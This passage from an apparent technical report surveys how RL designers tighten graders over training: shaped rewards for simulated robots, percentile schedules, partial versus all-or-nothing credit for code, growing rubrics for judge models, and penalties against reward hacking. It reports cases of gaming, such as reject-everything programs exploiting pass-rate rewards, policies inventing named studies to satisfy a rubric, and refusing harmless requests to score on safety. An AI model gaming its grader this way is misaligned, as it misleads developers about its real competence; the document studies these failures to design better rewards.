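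Training for this game lasted at most 1,000 epochs, so the shaped reward disappeared only as training ended. Training for a second game, sumo wrestling, lasted up to 2,000 epochs, leaving time to learn from wins and losses alone.

The animals also spent about 100 epochs learning to walk before they competed. Without this warm-up, the spider could learn to jump over its opponent and avoid a fight. The designers didn't want this, but phasing out the shaped reward wouldn't discourage it, because a spider that reaches the line first this way still wins under the final grader.

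### A target size that follows success

A fixed schedule keeps tightening the tolerance even if the policy has stopped learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Control of a Biomechanical Model of the Upper Extremity*, Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2020) made the target size depend on the policy's success instead. Their simulated human arm had to touch a target with its index finger. It lost one point for every hundredth of a second it took, so the reward didn't distinguish better movements from worse ones until the arm reached a target.

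The target started at 60 centimetres across. After every 10,000 training steps, the system tested the policy on 30 reaches of up to 1.5 seconds each and applied a simple rule:

- If more than 90% succeeded, the target shrank by 1 centimetre.
- If fewer than 70% succeeded, it grew by 1 centimetre.
- Otherwise, it stayed the same.

The gap between the two limits keeps random variation in test results from changing the target too often. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would trigger a change in only about one test in ten.

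One attempt in ten used a random target size between 0.1 and 60 centimetres, so that the policy kept practising on easy targets and occasionally tried very hard ones.

Shrinking the target's diameter by 1 centimetre makes the task slightly harder when the target is large but much harder when it is small. If successful reaches are spread evenly through the target, 95% of them still succeed when the diameter shrinks from 60 centimetres to 59, but only 30% do when it shrinks from 3 to 2. The rule compensates by shrinking the target again only after the policy succeeds at the current size.

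With the sheet of glass in place, the rule would stall. The target would keep alternating between the smallest size that the blocked hand can still touch and a size one centimetre smaller. The designer would at least see that progress had stopped, whereas a timetable would keep tightening the tolerance to levels at which the policy earned nothing.

### The percentile schedule

Animal trainers also had to decide when to raise the standard. In Skinner's example of the dog, the trainer judges this by eye. *Shaping in the 21st Century* (Galbicka, 1994) introduces applied researchers to percentile schedules, which laboratories had already used for two decades. These schedules replace the trainer's judgement with a formula that rewards a response if it is better than the k-th lowest of the last m responses.

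Suppose an arm is learning to reach, with m = 9 and k = 5. Its last nine attempts ended 31, 24, 22, 18, 17, 15, 12, 9 and 6 centimetres from the target. The fifth worst is 17, so the next attempt earns a reward if it ends closer than 17 centimetres. If the policy hasn't changed, the new attempt is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten attempts. It earns a reward in the best five places. In general, the probability of reward is

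1 − k / (m + 1)

which is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 here. After some practice, the last nine attempts might end 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centimetres away. The threshold is then 5 centimetres, but the probability of reward is still one half, the value that gives a 0/1 reward its greatest variance. With k = 8, the threshold would have been 9 centimetres in the first case and 2 in the second, with a reward probability of 0.2.

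The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that none tie. An improving policy beats its own recent record more often than the formula predicts. If the policy gets worse, the threshold loosens, so a rule that only tightens would have to keep the strictest threshold so far.

The steady reward rate doesn't show whether the policy can do the task. An arm that keeps pressing against the glass would still earn a reward about half the time for ending slightly nearer the button than usual. The designer therefore needs to measure success separately, using the final tolerance. Once the threshold reaches that tolerance, the designer can hold it there, since the task requires no more precision.

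### Reaching experiments from 2018 and 2020

Fournier and colleagues compared three ways of training a simulated two-jointed arm. The first always used the strictest tolerance, 0.02 in the simulator's units. The second chose at random among 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 for each attempt. The third, their adaptive method, chose one tolerance 16 times as often as another if success was changing twice as fast at that tolerance. All tests of final performance used the strictest tolerance.

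Over ten runs of each method, random tolerances clearly outperformed constant strictness, even though only about a quarter of the attempts used the strictest setting. This gain came from mixing tolerances without tightening them over time. The adaptive method did better still. It favoured loose tolerances for roughly the first 150,000 steps and used almost only the strictest one by the end. Fournier and colleagues didn't compare it with a fixed sequence of tolerances, so the experiment doesn't show how much a designer could gain just by setting the order in advance.

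Luo and colleagues moved to a harder task, in which the hand of a UR5e industrial robot arm had to match both the position and the orientation of a random target. They trained the arm in simulation with either a sparse or a dense reward. The sparse reward gave 1 for a success and −0.02 otherwise, while the dense reward replaced the −0.02 with a penalty that grew with distance. For each reward, they compared a constant strict tolerance with the timetable described above.

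| Reward and tolerance | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, always strict | 0% | 0% | 52.5 hours |
| Sparse, tightening | 71.5% | 70.5% | 19.7 hours |
| Dense, always strict | 95.0% | 95.0% | 22.5 hours |
| Dense, tightening | 98.2% | 98.0% | 18.0 hours |

With the sparse reward, training failed completely without tightening and succeeded most of the time with it. With the dense reward, tightening raised the success rate by about three percentage points and cut training time by a fifth. The dense reward without tightening was much more successful than the sparse reward with it. When distance is a good guide to progress, putting it directly into the reward can therefore help more than adjusting the threshold.

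The two sparse-reward runs also show how much the success of a tightening schedule depends on its starting tolerance and length. Luo and colleagues found by experiment that the arm began to learn with a starting tolerance of 0.25 (25 centimetres for position), whereas they used 0.15 for the dense reward. They also lengthened the tightening from 1,000 epochs to 2,500, because learning from the sparse reward was more sensitive to changes in tolerance.

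Fischer and colleagues had trouble finding fixed timetables that worked. When theיtimetables tightened too fast, the arm learned unnatural movements that often missed the target, and when they tightened too slowly, training took a very long time. The adaptive rule brought the target below 2 centimetres in 1.2 million steps, while various fixed timetables needed more than 3 million. In a later test with targets of several sizes, all 6,500 reaches succeeded.

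Luo and colleagues preferred a timetable because repeated testing takes computing time. The testing would probably have been worthwhile in Fischer and colleagues' experiment. Thirty test reaches take at most 4,500 simulated steps, which would add no more than 45% to each block of 10,000 training steps. Even with testing included, the adaptive rule would have needed fewer than 1.8 million steps.

All three teams gave the policy the current tolerance or target size as an input. Without this information, the same hand position could end one attempt successfully and count as a failure in another. The network that predicts future reward would then learn from contradictory examples, especially if training reused old attempts.

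### Adding smoothness after the task

Robot designers often care about how a robot moves as well as whether it reaches the goal. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, combined the two aims in a reward of

(1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

where the behaviour reward favours qualities such as smooth movement and low effort. A robot that stands still scores well on both, so with the full reward, standing still can pay better than a clumsy attempt at the task.

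The method starts with w = 0, so the robot first learns only the task. Once the task reward levels off at more than 1.5 times what random actions earned, w rises to its final value over 200,000 steps. The second grader can reward a motionless robot that earned nothing under the first, so it isn't simply a stricter version. But by then the robot has learned a better way to earn reward, which makes standing still less attractive.

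On four simulated object-handling tasks with a final w of 0.25, the two-stage method averaged 97.6% success, compared with 62.1% for training with the full reward from the start. On a mobile robot task, the two-stage method averaged 65.8% success over three values of w, compared with 52.4%. When w was 0.75, however, both methods had near-zero success on the object-handling tasks.

The timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. Switching after 250,000 steps gave worse results than switching after 500,000 or a million, but still beat using the full reward throughout. Raising w all at once worked nearly as well as raising it gradually. Freitag and colleagues suggest that sudden changes are tolerable here because the task reward remains part of the full reward. Switching only once performance reached a preset level failed in a task that involved a swimming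 fish, because performance stayed below that level and training never moved to the second stage.

### Circuit design with a fixed tolerance

Most of these experiments compare a changing grader with one that is strict from the start, so they don't show what would happen if the designer chose a small tolerance and never tightened it. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide a case from circuit design in *SLIC*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, to adjust transistor sizes in an amplifier. The model proposes changes, a simulator measures the new circuit, and the model can try again for up to eight rounds.

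A circuit design has to meet targets for gain (how much it amplifies), bandwidth (the range of frequencies it handles), power use and phase margin (a measure of stability). Xu and colleagues trained one version of the model with a 5% tolerance on these targets and another with none. When they tested both with the 5% tolerance, the first succeeded on 87.1% of tasks with familiar circuit layouts and the second on 81.7%. On new layouts, the figures were 70.6% and 60.1%. The first also did better when the test allowed no tolerance. The reported variation comes from repeating the tests rather than the training, so it doesn't show how much the result would differ between training runs.

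Training on near misses could have taught the model to stop just short of the targets, but the reward kept rising after a design met them. A failed design scored below 1, and a successful one scored between 1 and 1.5, with a higher score the further it exceeded its targets.

Suppose a design meets its gain and bandwidth targets exactly, has an ideal phase margin, and uses 1% too much power. With no tolerance, it fails and scores just under 1. With the 5% tolerance, it succeeds and scores about 1.142, and removing the excess power raises the score to 1.143. GRPO's rescaling can turn that small difference into a large advantage if every design in the group succeeds.

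Xu and colleagues suggest that the tolerance makes high rewards easier to reach early on, while the bonus keeps pushing the model toward the strict targets. In a separate comparison, adding the bonus raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points on familiar layouts and 12.1 points on new ones. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic grader also accepted near misses but had no such bonus.

The grader also gave no credit for low power to designs without positive gain, because a circuit can use very little power by not amplifying. Removing this check and a related one for distorted signals lowered success by 4.3 points on familiar layouts and 7.0 points on new ones.

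On a harder set of tasks, withholding credit for the easier targets until a design had nearly enough gain also raised success, from 58.0% to 63.5% on familiar layouts and from 50.3% to 56.5% on new ones. The rule orders the targets within a single grader, so it needs no schedule.

Xu and colleagues' result weakens the case for always tightening a lenient grader. But they compared two fixed tolerances and didn't test one that shrank from 5% to zero, which might have worked better than either. The tolerance was also small compared with the improvements the model had to make. In one example, the starting circuit used about 34 times its power budget, so a 5% allowance made little difference at that stage. Most of the early learning signal probably came from the partial credit for failed designs, which both versions of the model received.

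Luo and colleagues' sparse reward, by contrast, was the same for every reach within the tolerance, so training the arm only with the starting tolerance would have done little to encourage greater precision.

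## Moving from partial credit to all-or-nothing reward in code

Code is a harder case for a tightening schedule than reaching for a target, because a program that passes most of its tests may still need a rewrite. Two groups have tried the simplest version, which rewards the share of tests passed and later switches to all-or-nothing reward. One group's model went from solving nothing to solving nearly everything, but the other's did about as well as it would have with all-or-nothing reward alone.

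### Puzzles that the model could not solve

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a collection of programming problems. Some adapt Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape of colours. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot by that colour, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for describing factories, so language models couldn't have already seen solutions written in it.

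In a family of puzzles called HAS, the factory must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, had a pass@128 of zero on this family. Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO in three ways:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | No progress |
| Pass rate | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct |
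| Pass rate, then all-or-nothing | Under 1% correct for about 450 steps after the switch, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The model may have had a small chance of success despite a pass@128 of zero. If the researchers made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, a true success rate of 0.02% would have produced no successes about 8% of the time. The lenient stage may have raised a very low success rate somewhat. Each training step used 768 programs, so if one in 10,000 was correct at the switch, the strict grader would have rewarded one about every 13 steps. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of 16 a very large advantage, which could explain how learning started from so few successes.

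Sun and colleagues call this long wait and sudden rise grokking, and it also happened with Nemotron-14B, a larger model, on the same puzzles. It can happen without a lenient stage too. On a set of bouncing-ball simulation problems, some of which Qwen3-4B could already solve, all-or-nothing reward alone stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. A flat reward curve is therefore weak evidence that a strict grader has failed, unless the run is long.

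One of the model's early programs suggests why partial credit helped on HAS. To find blue, red, red, red, the program checked the colours one at a time, but it rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, when it should have resumed the search. It also left out some required syntax. After training, the model wrote a similar chain of checks in which each wrong colour led back to an earlier check. Correcting one of these routes makes the program judge more tapes correctly, so the pass rate can probably rise in small steps toward a full solution.

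Rewarding the pass rate also allows an obvious shortcut, because a factory that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which the tape lacks the sequence. This may be one reason why training on pass rate levelled off. Under all-or-nothing reward, such a factory earns zero.

### A harder family that stayed at zero

The lenient stage failed on another family, PREPEND, in which the factory must add colours to the front of the tape. The pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, but the share of fully correct programs stayed at zero, so a strict grader would have had no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues conclude that a warm-up works only if the family isn't too difficult for the model.

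The structure of the puzzle may matter too. Suppose the factory has to put blue and red at the front of the tape but can add colours only to the end. One solution is to add a yellow marker, then blue, then red, and then move the original colours from the front to the end, one at a time, until it reaches the marker. Removing the marker leaves blue and red followed by the original colours. A factory with only part of this procedure almost always produces the wrong tape, so the model gets few intermediate scores to guide it.

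A warm-up can also help when the model sometimes succeeds from the start. Qwen3-4B started with a small success rate on a third family, REGEX, in which the tape must match a pattern. After 100 steps of pass-rate reward, it learned faster and more steadily from all-or-nothing reward than without the warm-up.

### The same schedule on ordinary coding problems

Li and colleagues tested pass-rate reward on programming problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCode. They trained three models on 3,521 problems for 768 steps and evaluated them on 403 new ones. Most runs used GRPO, and some used RLOO, a similar method.

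| Model and method | Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | All-or-nothing | 40.6% | 57.6% |
| | Pass rate | 40.9% | 55.6% |
| | Pass rate, then all-or-nothing | 40.6% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | All-or-nothing | 41.0% | 58.8% |
| | Pass rate | 40.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | All-or-nothing | 46.4% | 59.1% |
| | Pass rate | 44.2% | 56.8% |
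| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | All-or-nothing | 22.9% | 30.5% |
| | Pass rate | 22.8% | 28.8% |

Pass-rate reward gave no reliable gain over all-or-nothing reward. In the first model's GRPO runs, it did better early in training, but the advantage disappeared. Its pass@16 was about two percentage points lower in all four comparisons, though the evidence for a real loss is modest. In the first comparison, 15 test problems were solvable only after training on all-or-nothing reward and 8 only after training on pass rate. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

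The tightening schedule switched to all-or-nothing reward after step 256. Its final scores were almost identical to those from using all-or-nothing reward throughout, so the lenient stage brought no lasting benefit on either measure.

The results on the training problems also provide little evidence that pass-rate reward let models solve problems they couldn't solve after all-or-nothing training. The first model could solve 2,650 of the problems after either kind of training and 774 after neither. It could solve another 52 only after all-or-nothing training and 45 only after pass-rate training.

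### Density and direction

The usual argument for partial credit is that it provides a denser reward signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, compares all-or-nothing reward to a cliff and partial credit to a ramp that always offers a direction to climb. In the guide's hardest mathematics run, 70% of steps under all-or-nothing reward produced no update.

Li and colleagues found that their pass-rate rewards were dense. Among groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three distinct values, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored between zero and one. So they checked whether the updates pointed toward correct programs.

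They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems for which the model's 16 sampled programs were all wrong. For each problem, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct reference program, y*. The researchers then made one small GRPO update using the 16 wrong programs and measured

Δ = log(probability of y* after the update) − log(probability of y* before it)

A positive Δ means the update made the reference program more likely. With pass-rate reward, Δ was close to zero for most problems. All-or-nothing reward would have given exactly zero, because every program in the group had failed. When the researchers added a rewritten version of the reference program to the group, Δ was clearly positive with either reward.

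The pass-rate updates did so little because they largely cancelled out. When the measurement was repeated for individual programs, some programs' updates made the reference more likely, while others in the same group made it less likely.

This measurement can miss progress, because a problem can have many correct programs and an update might raise the probability of some that don't resemble DeepSeek-R1's. Adding a version of the reference to the group was almost certain to raise the reference's probability, so that comparison mainly shows that the method can detect progress. The test also covers only one small step, whereas small gains could accumulate over the roughly 100 steps of the warm-up on HAS.

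Li and colleagues then asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each wrong program with the reference. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on heuristics or was too slow. Of the 392 problems, 318 had programs of both kinds. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, the update made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

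The first of these figures is more robust. It stayed between 28.8% and 37.4% when the researchers changed the instructions or used GPT-5.4 as the judge, while the share of problems with conflicting updates fell as low as 21.5%. The judge also had only one reference for each problem, so it may have counted some promising alternatives as harmful. In about two-thirds of the problems with both kinds of program, the best helpful program scored at least as high as the best harmful one. The pass rate therefore gives some information about progress, but with many exceptions.

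### A program that passes 84% of its tests

The grid exercise from the start of the report comes from this study. A brute-force program that multiplies all the numbers together and then divides by each one in turn outscored a program that was closer to correct. For the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the product is 60, and dividing it by 3 gives 20, the correct answer for the first position.

The method becomes too slow on large grids. The product of 100,000 nine-digit numbers has about 900,000 digits, and the program has to divide it 100,000 times.

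The exercise asks for answers modulo 12345, meaning the remainder after dividing by 12345. Keeping only remainders at each step would keep the numbers small, but it would break the division. For example, the product of 3, 4115 and 2 is 24,690, which leaves a remainder of zero. The answer for the first position should be 4115 × 2 = 8230, but dividing zero by 3 can't recover it. A correct program can avoid division by multiplying the product of everything before a position by the product of everything after it. The brute-force program therefore needs a new algorithm, while the lower-scoring one needs only a small fix.

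Suppose this more promising program passes 30% of the tests and two others in the group pass 50% each. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| Program | Pass rate | Advantage | Advantage if a correct program joins the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.84 | +1.57 | +0.83 |
| More promising program | 0.30 | −1.21 | −1.29 |
| Each of the other two | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.50 |
| Correct program | 1.00 | – | +1.46 |

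Training with partial credit makes the brute-force program, a dead end, more likely and the near miss less likely. The brute-force program keeps a positive advantage even when the group contains a correct program. All-or-nothing reward would give the correct program an advantage of +2 and each of the others −0.5. This is an argument for switching to all-or-nothing reward once correct programs start to appear, because partial credit is then less useful and still rewards dead ends.

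Some forms of partial credit favour slow programs by design. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gave programs more credit for handling larger inputs, starting at one-sixth for passing every test with an input of up to 100 characters. This left the model on an existing trade-off curve without improving on it.

### Why the two results may differ

Neither study ran its schedule on the other's problems, so the explanation is partly inference. The most obvious difference is the starting success rate. On HAS, all-or-nothing reward had almost no successes to reinforce, and the lenient stage supplied the missing signal. Li and colleagues' models learned from all-or-nothing reward alone, so they must have solved some of their problems early.

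But the starting success rate can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-4B started at just 0.09% in Fortran and still learned to program in it under all-or-nothing reward. The warm-up helped on REGEX, where the starting rate wasn't zero, and failed on PREPEND, where the model never produced a correct program.

How well the pass rate tracks progress probably also matters. On HAS, a factory that handles more tapes correctly is often closer to a full solution. On PREPEND, most of the work earns little credit until the whole procedure is in place. Ordinary coding problems often have a slow or heuristic solution that scores well but doesn't lead to a correct one. No one has run Li and colleagues' measurement on the HAS puzzles, so we don't know whether the pass-rate updates there pointed toward correct factories.

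The HAS puzzles also share a technique, so solving one can help with all the others. After the switch, the model made about 345,000 attempts at what was essentially one problem before its success rate jumped. But Li and colleagues' problems require many different algorithms. In the strict stage of their two-stage run, the model returned to each problem about nine times and wrote about 150 programs for it in total. If the lenient stage had raised the success rate on some problem from zero to 0.1%, the model would have had only a 14% chance of writing even one correct program for it in the strict stage. Sun and colleagues make a similar point about large mixed collections, in which the model seldom returns to any one hard problem.

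The two-stage run on ordinary problems is therefore good evidence that the schedule doesn't improve average performance on a broad collection. It is much weaker evidence about the hardest problems in that collection, the ones a lenient stage is meant to help with.

### Giving harder tests more weight

Wang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Binary* (2026) that partial credit can improve final performance if easy tests don't dominate the score. Most tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B before training. On 53% of the problems in one collection, more than 90% of the tests were each passed by over 80% of the model's programs.

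Their method, VeRPO, recalculates the weight of each test from the current group of programs. If a share ρ of the programs pass a test, its weight is

w = e^(−2ρ) / (number of tests with similar pass rates + a small constant)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass. The denominator, which the researchers estimate with a smooth curve, stops a large group of similar tests from outweighing the rest. In one of their examples, a problem has 100 easy tests that 95% of programs pass and ten hard ones that 20% pass.

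| | Easy tests passed | Hard tests passed | Pass rate | Score with difficulty weights only | Score with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 90 | 0 | 0.82 | 13.5 | 0.14 |
| Program B | 50 | 5 | 0.50 | 10.9 | 0.41 |

Program B solves some of the hard cases, but it ranks higher only with both corrections. VeRPO then adds the advantage from this weighted score to the advantage from all-or-nothing reward. As the policy improves and more programs pass a test, that test counts for less, so the emphasis moves to harder tests. Partial credit remains until the end of training, so this isn't a tightening schedule.

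VeRPO beat all-or-nothing reward by an average of 1.26 percentage points over six benchmarks when the model had one attempt at each problem. When it had up to four attempts, with feedback from the tests after each, the average gain was 3.12 points. The largest gain was on competition problems from the website Codeforces, and the variations that Wang and colleagues tested there show where it came from:

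| Reward, with up to four attempts | Codeforces pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard all-or-nothing | 31.61% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.41% |
| VeRPO without partial credit | 34.68% |
| VeRPO with plain pass rate as its partial credit | 35.75% |
| VeRPO | 40.44% |

Plain pass rate did worse than all-or-nothing reward, as Li and colleagues also found. VeRPO without partial credit scored three points above the standard method, so about a third of the gain came from other changes, such as a preference for solving problems in fewer attempts. Plain pass rate added only about one more point, and the new weights added almost five.

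The disagreement is about weighted partial credit. Li and colleagues also tried giving harder tests more weight, an idea they took from *MiMo* (2025), and got 40.4% pass@1 and 55.3% pass@16, no better than plain pass rate. But they set the weights before training, didn't correct for the number of easy tests, and didn't add an all-or-nothing term, so their result doesn't rule out Wang and colleagues' method.

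### Stronger results for partial credit

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, report a result that is harder to reconcile with Li and colleagues' findings. They trained Qwen3-4B-2507 to solve competition problems and to repair its own earlier attempts. Their grader runs the tests in order, and the reward is the square of the fraction of all tests that the program passes before its first failure.

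| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| All-or-nothing | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear partial credit | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared partial credit | 70.40% | 61.57% |

All-or-nothing reward barely improved the model, whereas even linear credit added four to six points. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also found a small advantage for using the plain pass rate as the reward, which scored 61.0 on LiveCodeBench v5 against 59.2 for all-or-nothing reward.

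Squaring shrinks the reward for programs that pass only a few tests. In the sorting exercise, the constant program passes two of ten tests, so it earns at most (2/10)² = 0.04, and only if those two tests come first. A nearly correct program that fails one test at a random position earns 0.285 on average. An honest attempt then earns 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.285, or about 0.049, which is more than the constant program earns, even at the start of training. Under pass-rate reward, an honest attempt earned barely half as much as the constant program.

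But the order of the tests now affects the reward. A nearly correct program earns nothing if it fails the first test and 0.81 if it fails only the last. The scheme works best if the early tests are easy and the later ones check the hard parts of the problem.

### Repairing existing software

Partial credit has a different flaw when the task is to change an existing program. Most of the tests check features that already work, so a model can pass them by changing nothing. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about 30 billion parameters to fix problems in software projects. Under plain pass-rate reward, its performance soon collapsed. When the model changed a score, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress. Edits that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3% of the positive advantages.

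CodeLift treats tests as a single group if the same edits pass them, and gives more weight to groups that fewer edits pass. Xu and colleagues compared this with their adaptation of VeRPO's weights, using two benchmarks of software repairs:

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Pro (Python), pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 34.63% | 16.54% |
| VeRPO weights | 34.45% | 19.50% |
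| CodeLift's grouped tests | 35.83% | 19.88% |
| Grouped tests, plus credit for intermediate versions | 38.30% | 20.16% |

VeRPO's weights made no difference on the first benchmark but helped on the second, which has more complex tasks. Grouping the tests helped on both, but by only 1.2 points on the first. Part of CodeLift's advantage there came from scoring the software at several points during an attempt, so the model could earn credit for useful work it later spoiled.

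A simpler remedy is to be strict about some requirements and lenient about others. The reward in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) is zero if an edit breaks any existing feature that the tests cover. Otherwise, it is the share of the requested changes that work. An edit that makes all 12 requested changes but fails one of 100 tests of existing features gets zero reward, as does an edit that leaves the code unchanged.

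### An experiment that could decide

The best test would use ordinary coding problems on which the starting model has a pass@128 of zero. Researchers could train the model only on these, so that it returns to each one often, and compare four rewards over the same number of steps, with several runs of each:

- all-or-nothing reward throughout
- plain pass rate, then all-or-nothing reward
- VeRPO's weighted partial credit, then all-or-nothing reward
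- VeRPO's weighted partial credit together with all-or-nothing reward throughout

If the starting success rate explains the result on HAS, training on plain pass rate and then all-or-nothing reward should beat training on all-or-nothing reward alone here too. If the direction of the updates matters more, the plain schedule should fail and the weighted ones should do better. Comparing the last two rewards would show whether well-designed partial credit needs to be phased out. Repeating Li and colleagues' measurement during the lenient stage would show whether the updates were moving the model toward correct programs before it wrote any.

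A companion experiment could keep the HAS puzzles but make the pass rate more misleading by adding many tests whose tapes lack the required sequence. These tests would raise the score of a factory that rejects every robot, but they wouldn't change which factories are fully correct. If the model still learned to solve the puzzles after the switch to all-or-nothing reward, the schedule would be less sensitive to misleading partial credit than Li and colleagues' analysis suggests.

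## Tightening the criteria of a model that judges answers

No test suite can check whether a story is moving or a counsellor's reply is helpful. For tasks like these, developers often use a second language model, the judge, as the grader, and give it a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

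reward = w₁ × (score on criterion 1) + w₂ × (score on criterion 2) + …

Scoring an answer against a list of criteria gives partial credit, just as scoring it against a set of tests does. But the judge has to interpret each criterion, while a test gives the same result every time. A designer can therefore make the criteria more demanding without making the judge any harder to fool.

### How a rubric becomes stricter

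The simplest change is to add criteria. A designer can also split broad criteria into narrower ones, as *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) does, or make credit harder to get. *AdvancedIF* (2025) gives a reward of 1 only if a response meets every criterion.

A stronger answer can show what the rubric is missing. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to compare the policy's highest-scoring response with a reference answer from GPT-4.1 at every training step. One criterion called for detailed examples and studies of how music affects plant growth, but the policy could satisfy it with a general discussion. The reference answer described particular studies, so the system rewrote the criterion to require at least two named studies or experiments.

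The designer can also penalise faults that appear during training. For another prompt in the same work, the task was to write a sports broadcast script, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote Python code. The system added a criterion that ruled out computer programs. A response that fails this kind of criterion gets zero reward, however well it meets the others.

### Closing one gap and opening another

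These changes don't always make a grader stricter, because they can raise the reward for some outputs. Suppose a rubric has two equally weighted criteria. One response meets both and earns 1, and another meets only the first and earns 0.5. The designer then adds a third, equally weighted criterion that only the second response meets. Both responses now earn 0.67, so the weaker one's reward has risen. This can't happen with an all-or-nothing reward, because an extra criterion can only turn acceptances into rejections.

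A stricter criterion can also make the rewards a worse guide. The new criterion about plants and music is stricter than the old one, since any response that names two studies would have met the old one too. But it doesn't require the studies to exist. A careful response that names no studies and a response that invents two could both pass before, and now only the one with invented studies does. Shan and Shao describe a related problem, in which a policy meets one criterion at the expense of another, for instance by refusing harmless requests to score well on safety.

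### Thirteen criteria, added one at a time

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, graded by a rubric that grew during training. The curriculum orders the criteria, not the prompts. For the first 100 steps, the only criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. Another is added every 100 steps, starting with plot coherence, then character, and ending with originality, the thirteenth. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the other half equally.

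The judge is a frozen copy of the untrained model. The policy writes eight stories for each prompt, and the judge compares them in pairs, one criterion at a time. A story's score on a criterion is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins. If it wins five of seven on the newest criterion and two of seven on each older one, its reward is 0.5 × 5/7 + 0.5 × 2/7 = 0.5.

Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward in a group is always one half. As with the percentile schedule, the standard rises as the policy improves, so the reward curve shows neither progress nor hacking. When the judge can't tell two stories apart, pairwise comparison still gives them different rewards, and the difference is noise. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small, idealised update changes true quality in proportion to the quality gained by letting the judge choose between two outputs. If the judge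 tends to choose the worse one, training makes the policy worse.

The growing rubric doesn't strictly tighten the grading, because the weight on following the prompt falls from 1 in the first stage to 1/24 in the last. An off-topic story that scored 0 in the first stage could score up to 0.96 in the last.

After 1,300 steps, the trained model's stories beat the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons on FictionBench, a fiction benchmark with GPT-5.2 as the judge. Training with a fixed rubric and absolute scores instead gave a win rate of 57.5%. Three human annotators preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. On another benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus also chose them more often in direct comparisons, but gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the untrained model's stories (40.0 against 40.8).

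The new method also reduced repetition. Its stories scored 7.5 on a measure of repeated phrases, compared with 11.5 for the untrained model and 13.6 after fixed-rubric training.

### What the curriculum contributed

The method changes two things at once, but Motwani and colleagues tested some of the combinations separately. HealthBench, in the last column, is a benchmark of health conversations.

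| Rubric | Scoring | FictionBench win rate | HealthBench improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absolute | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed | Pairwise | 69.6% | – |
| Growing | Absolute | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing | Pairwise | 73.9% | 14.6% |

On fiction, most of the gain came from pairwise scoring, which raised the win rate by 12 points with the fixed rubric and 18 with the growing one. The growing rubric raised the win rate by about four points with pairwise scoring and lowered it by two with absolute scores. Even the four-point gain may be noise, since each win rate is based on 40 pairs of stories.

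The order of the criteria doesn't seem to explain the gain either. Three runs with random orders reached 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, so moving from basic to advanced criteria had no visible advantage. Randomly dropping criteria from the fixed rubric gave 65.7% with absolute scores, ten points better than adding them one at a time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes random dropping, which varies the rubric without tightening it, because a policy can't easily exploit a changing rubric with a simple template.

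On HealthBench, the growing rubric accounted for most of the gain. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so absolute scores already provide most of the information. However, they drew many of their training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the benchmark partly measures how well the model met the criteria it trained on.

The paper doesn't report repetition scores for the separate parts, so it isn't clear which one made the stories less repetitive. Without the curriculum, the randomness of the policy's outputs fell to 83% of its starting level within 300 steps. With the full method, it was still at 93% when training ended. The curriculum may therefore help keep the outputs varied even if it adds little to the win rate.

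### Penalties for faults found during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, start with a reward model trained on human preferences instead of a rubric. Their system, Dynalize, adds penalties while the policy trains:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, and the reward model scores all 512.
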